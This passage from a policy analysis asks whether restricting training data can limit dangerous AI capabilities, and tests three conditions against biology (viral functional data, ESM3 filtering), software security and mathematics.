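Guarding data reduces danger only if people who lack the data also lack the ability. There are three ways this can fail. The ability may never have depended on that data, people may be able to get the data anyway, or they may reach the same ability by another route. A trigger based on what data enables therefore needs three conditions to hold:

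- the dangerous ability depends on particular data
- the data is scarce enough to guard
- nothing else can replace it, such as other data, more computing or experiments that a model runs for itself

Biology meets the first condition for some abilities. Filtering ESM3's training data nearly eliminated its ability to predict the effects of mutations in viruses, but not its ability to predict viral structure.

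The second condition separates the upper levels from level 1. Databases hold millions of viral sequences, but *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* notes that few come with detailed measurements of what the virus does. Even for the virus that causes COVID-19, such measurements cover only a small fraction of possible mutations. Producing more takes a laboratory and skilled staff, so there are relatively few places to guard. Because the proposal covers only new data, restricting sequences at level 1 would burden people who track diseases while leaving model developers with the millions that are already public. Level 1 is therefore hard to justify, except perhaps for viruses that nobody has sequenced before.

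The third condition is the least secure because better models may need less functional data, and more of it may become available. *AI and biosecurity* (2024) predicted that growing investment in data for biological models would speed up their progress. *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* describes functional data as a current barrier to more capable models, but adds that automated laboratories, some of which researchers can hire remotely, are doing a growing share of the work that produces it. A board could check whether restricting the data still limits what models can do by regularly training pairs of models with and without it, as ESM3's developers did. If both performed equally well, the restriction would no longer be justified.

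**Software security** fails all three conditions in most cases. A model that can find bugs to fix them can usually find bugs to exploit them, so removing the dangerous skill by cutting some of the code from the training data would also make the model a worse programmer. Public code is abundant, and security researchers publish lists of known flaws so that users will install the fixes. An agent can also manage without more data by running a program, trying an attack and seeing whether it works. AISI's agents did better on its simulated networks just by using more tokens.

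The exception is a list of unrepaired flaws, which is scarce and dangerous. But anyone who reads it could use it to do harm, with or without a model. A company's ordinary confidentiality rules should already cover it.

Classifying data by what it enables works even less well for mathematics. People attack ciphers with the same theorems they use to design them, and those theorems are in textbooks. A model can also practise on problems it sets itself, since a computer can check whether a formal proof is correct. Anthropic and OpenAI could not have prevented the discovery of the restricted weaknesses in cryptography by withholding a small set of hazardous papers from their models.

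A data label could still be useful after such a discovery. As long as only its finders know about an unpublished attack, a company could label the record of how they found it to keep that record out of the training data for its next public model.
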